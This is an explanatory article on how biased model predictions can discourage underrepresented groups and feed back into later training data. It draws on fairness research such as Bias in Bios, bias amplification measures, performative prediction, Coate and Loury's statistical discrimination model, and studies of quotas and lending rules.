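# Feedback loops between biased predictions and the behaviour of the groups they affect

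## The loop and how models come to underpredict a group

In machine learning, a feedback loop is a chain in which a model's output changes people or data, and the changed data shape the next model. In one version, a model underpredicts how often members of a minority group succeed or appear. Some members then apply, train or contribute less, and developers build the next model from records in which the group appears less often. Writers on algorithmic fairness have described such loops in hiring, university admission, lending, speech recognition and the text and images on the web. It is harder to establish how much of a gap each step passes on to the next, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

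De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the text after the first sentence. Recruiting software does much the same when it searches the web for candidates. Women made up 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test data. The simplest classifier, based only on which words appear in a biography, correctly labelled 71 percent of the male surgeons and 54.5 percent of the female ones. If a recruiter relied on it, women would make up 11.6 percent of the real surgeons on the resulting list.

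Suppose that hospitals fill their posts from such lists. Women surgeons hear of fewer openings. Female medical students see few women in senior posts, or hear that the software passes women over, and some choose another specialty. Ten years later, the web holds fewer biographies of women surgeons than it otherwise would, and someone trains a new classifier on it. In the new data, the word "she" is an even stronger sign that a biography does not belong to a surgeon.

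De-Arteaga and colleagues measured only the first step of this loop. They then simulated ten rounds with their neural-network classifier, assuming that each round's candidates are the people the classifier labelled correctly in the round before. The decline follows from that assumption. If the recognition rates for surgeons stayed fixed, the ratio of women to men would shrink by a factor of 0.545/0.71, or 0.77, in every round, and women would fall from 14.6 percent to a little over 1 percent after ten rounds. The simulation also let the difference in recognition change with the group's share, which speeds the fall. It leaves out people who enter the profession from outside or change their plans, so the classifier alone determines who remains.

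### The claim and what it needs

The claim is usually stated more strongly than this evidence supports. In the handbook chapter *Race and Gender*, Gebru (2019) argued that hiring tools trained on past data "create runaway feedback loops exacerbating existing societal biases". The loop Gebru describes works through who gets hired and who succeeds, and doesn't involve people being put off applying. In a company hostile to some groups, members of those groups don't get hired or don't thrive, and a model trained on that history favours everyone else. The people it favours then do well in surroundings that suit them, and their success becomes the next batch of training data.

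The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (October 2026) lists four mechanisms that recur wherever AI systems make decisions about people. The last is feedback, in which biased output becomes part of the next model's training data. This, too, can happen without any change in people's behaviour. *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people*, from the United Nations' information service (UNRIC), warns in less specific terms of inequality "baked in" to future systems.

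Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the whole loop in *BRIDGE the Gap*, a paper on the automated scoring of school science tests. In their account, underprediction discourages minority students, the students change how they behave and what they write, and the group becomes even scarcer in the data. They use this loop to motivate their work, but their experiments test the scoring model, not the students.

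Some results described as a "loop" show only part of one. In a study published in *Nature* in October 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT to write resumes for people with female and male names. It made the women 1.6 years younger on average, then ranked them as less qualified. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* called this a "self-fulfilling loop". Walsh, reporting for the University of California, added that the resumes gave women less work experience, and that older men got better ratings even when the researchers supplied the names themselves. But the same model wrote and rated the resumes, no applicant behaved differently as a result, and nobody trained a later model on the results.

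For the loop through discouragement to work, all of the following have to be true:

1. The model underpredicts the group.
2. The prediction reaches the group's members, as a decision, a score or an impression of who belongs.
3. Members respond by applying, training or contributing less.
4. Their response lowers the group's share of the records, or the success that the records show for it.
5. Developers train the next model on those records, and it underpredicts the group more than it would have done otherwise.

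A break anywhere in this chain stops the loop, and even an unbroken chain may transmit a representation gap too small to notice. A group has a representation gap when its share of an occupation, a user base or a dataset is lower than its share of the relevant population. These three shares can change independently. For example, women's share of surgeons' jobs may stay the same while their share of surgeons' biographies on the web falls, and a classifier learns only from the biographies.

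### What counts as underprediction

A model underpredicts a group when it predicts an outcome for the group's members less often than they actually have it. The direct measure is the group's actual rate minus its predicted rate. Many studies instead compare groups by their rates of missed positives, meaning the share of people with the outcome whom the model fails to identify. The surgeon figures are rates of missed positives, with the model missing 29 percent of the men and 45.5 percent of the women.

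A short identity in Wang and colleagues connects the two. Within any group,

predicted rate − actual rate = false positives − missed positives,

where both terms on the right are shares of the whole group. Take 1,000 applicants of whom 300 would succeed. A model picks 240 people: 210 of the 300, and 30 who would have failed. The predicted rate is 24 percent, the actual rate 30, and the underprediction 6 points. Now let the model wrongly pick 90 people instead of 30. The predicted rate climbs to 30 percent and the underprediction disappears, yet the same 90 capable people still get a refusal. For the group's share of those admitted, the first measure is the one that counts. A capable person deciding whether to apply again has met with a miss, and for her the second is closer to the mark.

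A low prediction may also be right. On the California Science Test, which Wang and colleagues studied, human raters gave the top score to a median of 3.76 percent of English language learners' answers. A model that gave their answers the top score at the same rate would not underpredict these students, even if they found the result discouraging. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's report describes a model that did underpredict a group. A large American online lender used it to price loans, and it rated women as riskier borrowers than their actual repayments justified.

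In other cases, it is harder to tell whether a model underpredicts a group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes how Austria's public employment service scored job seekers on their prospects and gave systematically lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programmes. If employers in Austria do hire such people less often, the scores could be accurate forecasts of the labour market and still do harm. An accurate forecast can also start a feedback loop, because people who expect a smaller return from investing in skills have reason to invest less (economists study this as statistical discrimination). Correcting a model's errors will not help when its low predictions are accurate, so the remedy depends on whether they are.

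### Where underprediction comes from

The simplest cause of underprediction is how a system turns a correct estimate into an answer. If a model cannot tell 100 applicants apart and 30 of them would succeed, its best estimate for each is a 30 percent chance of success. If the system always outputs the most likely outcome, it predicts "fail" for all 100, and the predicted success rate drops from 30 percent to 0. If it instead samples, predicting "succeed" with a probability of 30 percent for each applicant, it predicts about 30 successes.

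Designers still have a reason to predict the most likely class. It is the right answer for 70 applicants in 100, whereas sampling is right for only 58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) make the general point in *Men Also Like Shopping* that a classifier trained purely for accuracy on unbalanced data learns to always give the majority label, because its mistakes on the minority barely lower its accuracy. Sampling preserves the group's 30% success rate in its predictions, but only about 9 of the 30 applicants it picks would succeed, so it misses about 21 of the 30 who would have succeeded.

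Language models usually generate text by sampling, but often with a temperature setting that makes likely options even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, a model picks between two options with chances of 30 and 70 percent about 16 and 84 percent of the time, so the less likely option appears about half as often as it should.

A classifier that outputs only the likeliest class underpredicts a group when its members fall below the cutoff. Suppose that a certain kind of ambiguous biography belongs to a surgeon 60 percent of the time if the subject is a man and 40 percent if she is a woman. The classifier labels all of the men surgeons and none of the women, turning a 20-point difference into a 100-point one. The biographies studied by De-Arteaga and colleagues showed a milder effect. When they removed first names and swapped the gendered words, changing nothing else, their simplest classifier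 changed its answer for 5.5 percent of the people. Deleting names and pronouns before training shrank the differences between men and women but did not remove them. The correlation between women's share of an occupation and how much better the classifier recognised women than men in it fell only from 0.85 to 0.74. Another classifier could still use the remaining text to guess the subject's gender correctly about two times in three. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) used the same collection of biographies with a newer kind of classifier, a fine-tuned language model, and again found that surgeons were recognised less often when the biography says "she".

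The second cause is scarce data, which make estimates noisy. For a true rate of 30 percent, the standard error is about 4.6 points with 100 cases and under half a point with 10,000. But noise alone makes a small group look better than it is about as often as worse, so something else must make the errors mostly downward. Wang and colleagues give one possible explanation. Standard training minimises the average error over all examples, so each group influences the model in proportion to its share of the data. In their case, top-scoring answers by English language learners were less than 1 percent of all answers, so the model learned what a top answer looks like almost entirely from other students and marked down good science in unfamiliar phrasing.

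Collecting more records from the group may not always help. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deleted some or all of the disadvantaged group's records from the training data in seven datasets, five of tables and two of medical images. They then measured the difference between groups in the share of positives correctly recognised on an unchanged test set. Removing all women from a census dataset on income widened that difference from 8 to 21 points. In a set of chest X-rays, it rose from 1 point to 6. In the other six comparisons, the difference shrank or changed too little to distinguish from chance.

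This result casts doubt on the loop's last step, which assumes that fewer records make a worse model. But the tests on tables used simple models and features, such as hours worked, that may mean much the same for everyone, so they don't settle the matter. Written answers can differ more between groups. Wang and colleagues could tell the answers of English language learners from those of other students at the same score, with an accuracy measure of 0.79 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When groups express the same thing differently, one group's records are a poorer guide to the other. But extra records had mixed effects even in this case. Adding 20 genuine top answers by English language learners cut the model's excess disparity by three quarters on one test question, barely changed it on another and slightly raised it on a third.

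The third cause is in the labels, the recorded outcomes that a model learns to reproduce. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm widely used in American health care to find patients with high needs. It used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need, but cost also depends on access to care. According to Baumann's summary of the case, the algorithm favoured white patients over Black ones, and fewer Black patients got the support they needed. Such a model can predict cost very well, but it underpredicts the needs of patients with less access to care because it learns from records of past treatment.

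Mislabelling members of a group does more damage than leaving them out of the data. Ceccon and colleagues switched the labels of some positive cases in the disadvantaged group to negative. In the census data, mislabelling one in five of the women with high incomes widened the difference to 21 points, the same as leaving out every woman. Mislabelling all of them widened it to 55 points. The harm was greatest where the other features revealed who belonged to which group, because a model can then learn a harsher standard for the disadvantaged group even if group membership is not one of its inputs.

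These findings suggest that *who* drops out matters more to the loop than how many do. Ceccon and colleagues deleted successes and failures alike, which left the group's success rate in the remaining records unchanged. Discouragement may instead affect some members of a group more than others. If the strongest candidates have good alternatives and stay away, the group's recorded success rate falls, and the effect on the next model is much more like that of false labels than of missing data. If the weakest stay away, the recorded success rate rises, and the loop may even run in reverse.

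### Measuring how much a model adds

A model can exaggerate the inequality in its training data, which researchers call bias amplification, though even a faithful copy would keep the gap in place. In an early study from 2017, Zhao and colleagues measured this in systems that label pictures. For each activity, they counted how often the person doing it was labelled a man or a woman, first in the training data and then in the model's predictions on new pictures. Men were 33 percent of the people cooking in the training data but 16 percent in the predictions. For "serving", the share of men fell from 40 percent to 12 percent. On average, the skew towards the more common gender grew by 5.0 percentage points across 212 activities, and by 3.6 points in a second dataset covering 66 kinds of object.

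Amplification for cooking was much larger than average, and fewer than half of the activities (46 percent) showed any. It was strongest, at 7.2 points, for activities in which one gender made up at least 70 percent of the training examples. This is what one would expect if the cause is that the model always outputs the likeliest class, since that rule pushes shares towards 0 or 100 percent. A repair tested in the same paper supports this explanation. It left the trained model unchanged and constrained its answers, as a batch, to stay within 5 points of the gender ratios in the training data. On new test pictures, this removed 40 percent of the amplification for activities and 47 percent for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy.

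Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, pointed out that this measure mixes different kinds of error and ignores how common each group is to begin with. Shown a man cooking, a system may label him a woman or fail to label the activity as cooking. Both errors lower the count of men cooking, but only the second resembles overlooking a group's members for a role. Wang and Russakovsky's replacement measures the two directions of error separately. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) adopted it, but warned that a score of zero means only that the predictions are exactly as biased as the labels, not that the labels are fair. An algorithm that reproduced health costs perfectly would score zero. *DPA* (2024) adds that some measures based on counting pairs fail on balanced datasets, while others cannot detect when a model *reduces* bias. It instead measures how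 well one can guess, say, a person's gender from the labels, and whether the model's output makes the guess easier.

With the directional measure, Wang and colleagues found amplification on all five science questions they tested. The human raters had already given fewer top scores to English language learners, and the model widened that gap by 3.4 to 9.0 percent, or 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points. The effect was consistent but small, and it came from a fairly old type of language model that they deliberately trained on very little data. Whether such a small effect can matter depends on what happens to it in later rounds.

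### How a decision gets back into the data

In 1948, the sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false prediction that makes itself true. His example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it is failing and withdraw their money. He also applied the idea to prejudice. White trade unionists excluded Black workers because they saw them as strikebreakers, which left those workers little choice but to take strikebreaking jobs. Similarly, if a model underpredicts a group and enough of its members give up on training as a result, the low prediction becomes accurate. An audit at that point will find no error, even though the earlier error caused the gap between groups.

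Perdomo and colleagues formalised the idea mathematically in 2020 under the name performative prediction, which covers cases where deploying a model changes the outcomes it predicts. They were interested in performatively stable models, which *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes as models that stay the same when retrained on the outcomes that follow from their own use. Such a model fits the outcomes it helps produce, but those outcomes may not be good.

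"Performative" covers many routes, so Pagan and colleagues sorted them by the part of the process that a decision alters. They checked the scheme against 27 papers and arrived at five types of loop:

- **Sampling:** the decision changes who turns up next time. A college admits few people from one group, and fewer of its members apply the following year.
- **Individual:** the decision changes the people themselves. A news site recommends articles to a reader, and the articles shift the reader's opinions.
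- **Feature:** the decision changes what the model can observe about someone. A borrower repays a loan and gets a higher credit score.
- **Model:** the decision settles which cases enter the training data. An employer learns how well the people it hired perform and never finds out about the rest, a problem known as selective labels.
- **Outcome:** the decision changes the result it was meant to forecast. A lender charges a risky customer more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

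The discouragement loop combines two of these loops. People who stop applying create a sampling loop, and people who stop training create an individual one. Either loop can affect the next model only through new records. Pagan and colleagues also allow for people who react strategically, such as applicants who study harder because they know the admission rule. The same low score may therefore lead one person to give up and another to work harder, and we can't tell from the classification which response is more common.

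A loop can also correct a biased prediction. Pagan and colleagues simulated each type of loop on an imaginary video platform with 1,000 users in two groups. In the feature loop, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest in a video by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the error vanished as it gathered new clicks. The sampling loop instead shrank one of the groups. Users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers joined in proportion to each group's current size. The group with the lower average interest fell from 504 users to 89 and then stayed at about that level.

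### Entrenching a gap without a runaway

That last result, a gap that opens and then stops, is easier to understand with a small piece of algebra. Let the gap be the number of percentage points by which a group's share of an occupation falls short of its share of the population. Suppose that each round turns this gap into the next as follows:

next gap = *a* × this gap + *c*

Here *c* stands for outside causes, which would produce a gap with no model involved, such as unequal schooling. The number *a* is the feedback gain, the fraction of this round's gap that the loop carries into the next. The equation is an illustration and nobody has fitted it to data. To find where it comes to rest, set the next gap equal to this one, which gives *c*/(1 − *a*) as long as *a* is below 1. With *c* at 2 points and no gap at the start, the rounds go like this:

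| Feedback gain *a* | After 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no loop) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 points |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 points |
| 0.8 | 2 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 10 points |
| 1.1 | 2 | 4.2 | 12.2 | 31.9 | no limit |

Only the last row is a runaway loop in Gebru's sense, though at exactly 1 the gap also grows forever, by 2 points a round. In the row for 0.8, the loop amplifies the gap each round until it levels off at 10 points, of which the outside causes explain 2. The loop entrenches the gap by keeping it larger than those causes alone would make it. A loop can do this even while the gap is shrinking. With the same *a* and *c*, a gap that starts at 20 points falls to 18, then 16.4, and continues towards 10, so a shrinking gap doesn't prove that the loop is harmless.

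A higher gain also entrenches a gap by making it last longer after its outside causes are gone. If those causes all disappeared at once, a 10-point gap with a gain of 0.8 would still be about 5 points after three rounds and 1 point after ten. With a gain of 0.5, a 4-point gap would shrink to half a point after three rounds.

The feedback gain is the product of the steps in the loop, so each step is worth studying separately. Four steps lead from one model's underprediction to the next model's. If each passed on 80 percent of what it received, which would be a strong effect for any of them, the gain would be 0.41 and the gap would settle at 3.4 points. If one of the four steps were instead a model that widened the gap by a factor of 1.09, the largest widening that Wang and colleagues measured, the gain would be 0.56. A model that doubled the gap, as happened with the men cooking in the data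 of Zhao and colleagues (from 17 points short of half to 34), would raise the gain to 1.02, just above the level at which the gap keeps growing. Runaway growth is therefore possible, but it takes an extreme model together with three strong human and institutional responses.

Pagan and colleagues say that positive feedback is guaranteed to make a system unstable only if the system is linear. But the equation above is linear and has positive feedback, and it still settles whenever *a* is below 1, so whether it settles depends on the size of the gain, not its sign. Real loops also don't stay linear for long. A group's share cannot fall below zero, and the gain may change as the most easily discouraged people leave and the determined ones remain.

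## How lower expected returns reduce investment

In a linear feedback loop with a gain below 1, a gap that has no outside cause shrinks to zero. Since the early 1970s, economists have built models in which such a gap can last forever, even though both groups start with the same talent and face the same costs, and the people judging them hold accurate beliefs. The gap lasts because people decide whether to train based on the return they expect.

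### Judging people partly by their group

Statistical discrimination means judging individuals partly by beliefs about their group because information about each person is imperfect. The economist Edmund Phelps gave the idea a mathematical form in 1972. Suppose that an employer sees an applicant's test score and knows that the test is noisy. The best estimate of the applicant's skill then lies somewhere between the score and the average of the applicant's group:

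estimate = *k* × score + (1 − *k*) × group average

The number *k* runs from 0 for a worthless test to 1 for a perfect one. Two applicants who both score 80 may get different estimates because their groups have different averages. With *k* at 0.8 and averages of 50 and 40, the estimates are 74 and 72. The estimates may also differ because the test is noisier for one group. If both averages are 50 but *k* is 0.8 for one group and 0.4 for the other, the estimates are 74 and 62.

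A noisier test reduces the return on skill. Ten more points of real skill raise the expected estimate by four points in the group with the noisier test and by eight in the other. The employer still does not underpredict the group as a whole, because the errors at the top and the bottom cancel out. A member who scores 20, for example, gets an estimate of 38 instead of 26.

In both cases the groups differ from the start, in skill or in how well the test works for them. Arrow's *The Theory of Discrimination* (1971, published in a book in 1973) showed that discrimination can arise without such a difference. When workers choose whether to acquire skills, an employer's low opinion of a group can cause the low skill the employer expects. Minority workers in Arrow's model earn less for the same work. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, kept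 the idea but assumed equal pay within each job, because unequal pay is illegal and fairly easy to detect. Their groups differ in how often employers give them the better job, which makes the model a good fit for software that selects people.

### From belief to behaviour

Each worker in Coate and Loury's model decides early on whether to make an investment, such as working hard at school, that qualifies them for a demanding job. The cost varies from person to person, but in the same way in both groups. Employers cannot see who has invested. They see the worker's group and a noisy test result, which is equally informative for everyone. Four steps lead from what employers believe about a group to what its members do:

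1. The belief sets a standard. Let π be the share of the group that employers believe to be qualified. They select a worker with test result θ if *r* ≥ φ(θ) × (1 − π)/π. Here *r* is the gain from selecting a qualified worker divided by the loss from selecting an unqualified one, and φ(θ) is how many times likelier the result is for an unqualified worker than for a qualified one. The lowest result that passes is the standard, *s*(π), and it falls as the belief rises.
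2. The standard sets the return on investing, β(*s*). This is the value of the job multiplied by the difference between a qualified and an unqualified worker's chance of getting it.
3. Workers invest if their cost is no higher than the return. If *G*(*c*) is the share of workers whose cost is *c* or less, a share *G*(β(*s*)) of the group invests.
4. The share who invest must match the belief. Otherwise employers notice and revise it.

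Together these steps give the equilibrium condition:

π = *G*(β(*s*(π)))

A belief that satisfies it is a self-confirming equilibrium, a stable state in which a belief about a group produces the behaviour that makes the belief true. (Strictly, some solutions are unstable, and a small error by employers is enough to set the belief moving away from them.)

The condition can have several solutions because the return to training is positive only at intermediate standards. If the standard is so low that everyone passes or so high that nobody does, training makes no difference. As the share of a group that employers believe is qualified rises from 0 to 100 percent, the share who invest therefore starts at zero, rises and falls back to zero, so the two shares can be equal at more than one point. As long as training costs everyone something, one solution is always zero, because employers who think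 that nobody in a group is qualified select nobody, and then nobody has a reason to train. Coate and Loury proved that there are at least two more solutions if, at some standard, the share who would invest is larger than the share employers must believe is qualified to set that standard. Employers can then hold a different one of these beliefs about each of two groups and find both confirmed by experience.

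Employers also lose from the lower belief, since they have fewer qualified people to choose from. But no employer can fix this alone. Workers don't know which employer they will meet, so their incentive to invest depends on the standards of all of them. Coate and Loury point out that a single employer dealing with its own staff could try different standards to test its beliefs. A company whose software scores applicants for much of an industry might be able to run the same experiment.

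### Two beliefs that both come true

A small example with invented numbers illustrates this. Qualified people get an A, B or C on a test with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and unqualified people with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The evaluator selects anyone who is at least 50 percent likely to be qualified. Being selected is worth 1, and the cost of becoming qualified is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the group, so 40 percent of people invest when the return is 0.4.

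Everything turns on the people with a B. If the evaluator believes that 50 in 100 people are qualified, it expects 20 Bs from the qualified and 15 from the unqualified. A person with a B is then 57 percent likely to be qualified, and the evaluator selects them. If it believes that only 40 in 100 are qualified, it expects 16 Bs from the qualified and 18 from the unqualified. The probability drops to 47 percent, and the same grade now means rejection. Working through the other grades in the same way gives four ranges of belief:

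| Belief about the share qualified | Grades the evaluator selects | Chance if qualified | Chance if unqualified | Share who invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/6 (17%) | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1/6 to 3/7 (17–43%) | A | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 3/7 to 6/7 (43–86%) | A and B | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| Above 6/7 (86%) | A, B and C | 100% | 100% | 0% |

If the evaluator believes that 50 percent of a group invests in training, 50 percent do, and a belief of 40 percent is self-confirming in the same way. The evaluator selects 65 percent of the group it holds the higher belief about (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) and 26 percent of the other group (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1). The two groups were identical to begin with, but they now differ by 10 percentage points in training and 39 in selection.

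Suppose half of a group is qualified, but a model underpredicts that share. The evaluator selects the Bs only if the predicted share is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. If the model predicts 45 percent, the evaluator still selects the Bs, half of the group still invests, and the next round of data corrects the error. The same happens with any underprediction of less than about 7 points. If the model predicts 42 percent, or 30, the evaluator selects only the As, and investment falls to 40 percent. The next model then accurately predicts 40 percent, and investment stays at that level.

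The feedback gain depends on the size of the error. An error of 5 points has a gain of zero, while an error of 8 points becomes a permanent gap of 10 points. An error of more than 33 points takes the belief below 1/6, and the group stops investing. A belief that is far too generous has the same result. At a belief of 90 percent, the evaluator selects everyone, so nobody trains. In the next round it finds no qualified people and selects no one.

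The last case shows that discouragement in this model depends on how much effort raises a person's chance of success, rather than on the chance itself. When the evaluator stops selecting people with a B, a qualified person's chance drops from 90 to 50 percent. Investment drops by only 10 points, because an unqualified person's chance also falls, from 40 to 10 percent. If a better test kept the qualified person's chance at 50 percent but cut the unqualified person's to zero, the return would be 0.5, the same as under the lenient rule.

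Someone who already has the skill and is deciding whether to apply, however, should consider the chance of success itself, which drops from 90 to 50 percent. A model can therefore discourage people from applying without discouraging them from training, or the reverse. Experiments have tested whether people respond to either incentive as closely as this theory assumes.

The evaluator's belief about each group is exactly right, but it applies a cutoff when it selects people. As a result, it selects 26 percent of the disadvantaged group when 40 percent are qualified, a gap of 14 points. In the other group, the share it selects is 15 points higher than the share who are qualified.

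Such traps are far from inevitable. In this example, two positive solutions exist only if selection is worth between about 0.86 and 1.07. If it is worth 1.1, the strict rule leads 44 percent to invest. That is above the tipping point, so the evaluator starts to select people with a B and investment rises to 55 percent. If selection is worth only 0.8, investment falls to 32 percent even in a group that starts at 50 percent.

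The trap also requires the evaluator to hold separate beliefs about the two groups. If the disadvantaged group makes up a fifth of applicants and the evaluator ignores group membership, its belief about every applicant is 48 percent (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 40). It selects everyone with an A or a B, and the gap closes in one round. Coate and Loury considered ignoring group membership as a solution but did not pursue it, because a regulator would need to see everything an employer sees to check that the employer treats equal results equally. This check is easier with scoring software that records its inputs. But the solution works only if the same result means the same thing in both groups.

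### When groups look different to the model

*Bias in Bios* found that a classifier can recognise women surgeons less often than men even without names and pronouns, so the assumption that results mean the same for everyone is a strong one. Computer scientists have since dropped it. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) calls Coate and Loury's paper an "important intellectual precursor" of their work on how fairness develops over time. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, replaced the single test result with any number of features, such as those in a CV or a reference letter, and let the features of equally qualified people differ between groups. An institution trains a classifier, people respond to it, and the institution retrains it on the changed population. A person invests if

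*w* × (TPR − FPR) > cost

where *w* is the value of being selected, TPR is the share of qualified people in the person's group whom the classifier selects, and FPR is the share of unqualified people in it whom the classifier selects. This is Coate and Loury's return again, except that it can now differ between groups that face the same classifier.

If one classifier can tell the qualified from the unqualified perfectly in every group, there is no trap. Only one equilibrium above zero remains, in which everyone invests whose cost is less than *w*. The trouble begins when each group has a perfect rule of its own but the institution must use one rule for both. Take a score from 0 to 1. The qualified members of a group X are those who score above 0.6, and the qualified members of a group Y are those who score above 0.8. The groups are of equal size, a wrong selection costs the institution as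 much as a right one gains it, and being selected is worth 0.4. Costs again run evenly from 0 to 1. The formulas of Liu, Wilson and colleagues then give these results:

| Cutoff for both groups | Share of X who invest | Share of Y who invest | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 30% | Yes |
| 0.67 | 33% | 33% | No |
| 0.8 | 20% | 40% | Yes |

With the cutoff at 0.8, the classifier misses half of X's qualified members. This underprediction discourages members of X from investing, and the group's investment is half of what it could be. With the cutoff at 0.6, members of Y also invest less, because the classifier selects a quarter of the unqualified as well as all of the qualified, which makes training less necessary. The balanced outcome exists, but the smallest measurement error pushes the institution towards one of the unequal outcomes.

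Outcomes can be unequal even when neither group has worse features. In another version of the model, Liu, Wilson and colleagues made the two groups mirror images of each other, and the stable outcomes still favoured one or the other. When the institution loses more from a wrong selection than it gains from a right one, that version has no stable outcome, and the institution switches back and forth between a rule that suits one group and a rule that suits the other.

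An obvious remedy is to train a separate model for each group, where the law allows it. If each group has a perfect rule, both groups reach their highest possible rate of investment. But if even the best model for a group makes mistakes, separate models can do harm by letting the institution hold a low opinion of one group and apply a discouraging standard to it, as in the example with grades, when a joint model would have raised that group's investment.

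Liu, Wilson and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation based on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When costs were spread evenly, separate models raised the share of white and Asian people who invested in being able to repay and lowered it for Black and Hispanic people, in each case by less than 3 percentage points. When the researchers chose cost distributions that create several equilibria, the effects became large and depended on where a group started, and one group could get stuck at a much lower rate than under a joint model. The credit scores supply realistic differences between groups, but the costs are invented, so the simulation cannot show how likely these effects are in practice.

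Subsidies that make it cheaper to become qualified worked better. Liu, Wilson and colleagues proved that for a single group such a subsidy always creates an equilibrium with more investment than before, even when the classifier is imperfect, but they could not guarantee that the group reaches it. In the simulation, lowering the average cost for Black people raised their investment under both joint and separate models. But when that average fell below 0.35, compared with 0.6 for everyone else, their final investment rate dropped again, in at least one case because the system had begun to cycle. Large subsidies for one group also reduced investment by others. All of these results assume that the institution knows its error rates exactly. In practice, it learns outcomes only for the people it selects, so it may judge a group more accurately the more of its members it hires.

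### How a quota can lower the return to effort

If a belief is holding a group back, a rule that forces the evaluator to act against the belief might break the loop. Coate and Loury studied a requirement to select both groups at the same rate, which computer scientists call demographic parity. This requirement breaks the loop in the example with grades. Suppose the disadvantaged group is small, and the evaluator complies by selecting more of its members while treating everyone else as before. The evaluator has to raise the group's selection rate from 26 to 65 percent. Selecting everyone with a B brings the rate to 60 percent, and selecting one in eight of those with a C makes up the rest. The return on training rises from 0.40 to 0.44, and 44 percent of the group invests. The belief has passed the tipping point, so the evaluator would go on selecting people with a B even if the rule ended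 after a single round.

Coate and Loury's own example can end very differently. Their test has three results, pass, unclear and fail, and only qualified people pass and only unqualified people fail. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of qualified people pass and 40 percent get an unclear result, while 20 percent of unqualified people get an unclear result and 80 percent fail. Mistakes are harmful enough that the evaluator selects only people who are at least 80 percent likely to be qualified. Being selected is again worth 1, and the cost of investing is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Once more there are two self-confirming beliefs. If the evaluator believes that 80 percent of a group is qualified, it selects people with unclear results, and 80 percent invest. If it believes that 60 percent is qualified, it rejects people with unclear results, and 60 percent invest. The selection rates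 are 84 and 36 percent, respectively.

A quota now requires 84 percent for both groups. For the disadvantaged group, the evaluator has to select everyone with an unclear result and half of those who fail. People who train are certain to get the job, but people who don't train get it 60 percent of the time. The return on training falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and so does the share who invest. To meet the quota in the next round, the evaluator has to select two thirds of those who fail, which lowers the return again. The process settles with 20 percent of the group qualified:

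| | Other group | Disadvantaged group, no quota | Disadvantaged group, with quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share selected | 84% | 36% | 84% |
| Share qualified | 80% | 60% | 20% |

The quota has closed the occupation's representation gap but tripled the gap in qualifications. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. If the quota ends, the group returns to 60 percent rather than 80, so it keeps its employment gains only while the quota is in force.

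Coate and Loury proved that with this kind of test and evenly spread costs, a patronising equilibrium is the only stable outcome if more than half of the other group invests and the disadvantaged group is small enough, which with the numbers used here means less than a tenth of applicants. If the disadvantaged group is larger, the evaluator might prefer to meet the quota by selecting fewer people from the other group. Coate and Loury also give a rough rule that quotas are safe when the test reveals little about who has invested, or when investing is a poor deal for the average worker even under the best standard, so their results don't show that quotas usually fail. They do show that equal selection rates cannot prove a quota is working, and that one must also look at the difference in prospects between people who invest and people who don't.

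A bonus paid to workers avoids the problem, because it adds to the reward for training and leaves the employer free to turn unqualified people away. In the example with grades, a bonus of 0.1 for each selected member of the disadvantaged group raises the low return from 0.40 to 0.44, past the tipping point, and the government can withdraw it once the evaluator's belief has changed. Paying employers to select from the group is riskier, because a small payment helps but a large one leads them to select people whether or not they have trained. A bonus for workers is useless only in the worst case, when employers select nobody from the group and so nobody expects to collect it. Coate and Loury conclude that a quota then seems to be the only solution.

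### Lending rules that harm the group they favour

A fairness rule can also backfire without changing anyone's effort. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied how a bank's loan decisions, based on credit scores, affect a group's average score one round later. They used the same credit score data from 2003 and assumed that a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. A loan therefore raises the expected score only of people whose chance of repaying is above two thirds.

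If a default costs a bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, the bank lends only to people who are at least 80 percent likely to repay. A loan raises a borrower's expected score when the chance of repayment is above two-thirds, so the bank refuses some loans that would help borrowers but makes none that lower their expected scores. When a rule forces the bank to lend to Black and white applicants at the same rate, its cutoff for Black applicants drops so far below two-thirds that the average score of Black borrowers falls. If a default costs the bank ten times what it earns, the same rule does not lower that average, because the bank starts from a cutoff of about 91 percent and the rule can add many more loans that help borrowers.

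Another rule, equal opportunity, requires the bank to lend at the same rate to the people in each group who would repay. It did not lower the average score in either simulation. But Liu, Dean and colleagues also proved that in other circumstances it can cause the same harm as equal lending rates, or even lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without any rule. As with quotas, the risk of too much lending is greater for a small group, because the bank loses less money by changing its treatment of a few people than of many.

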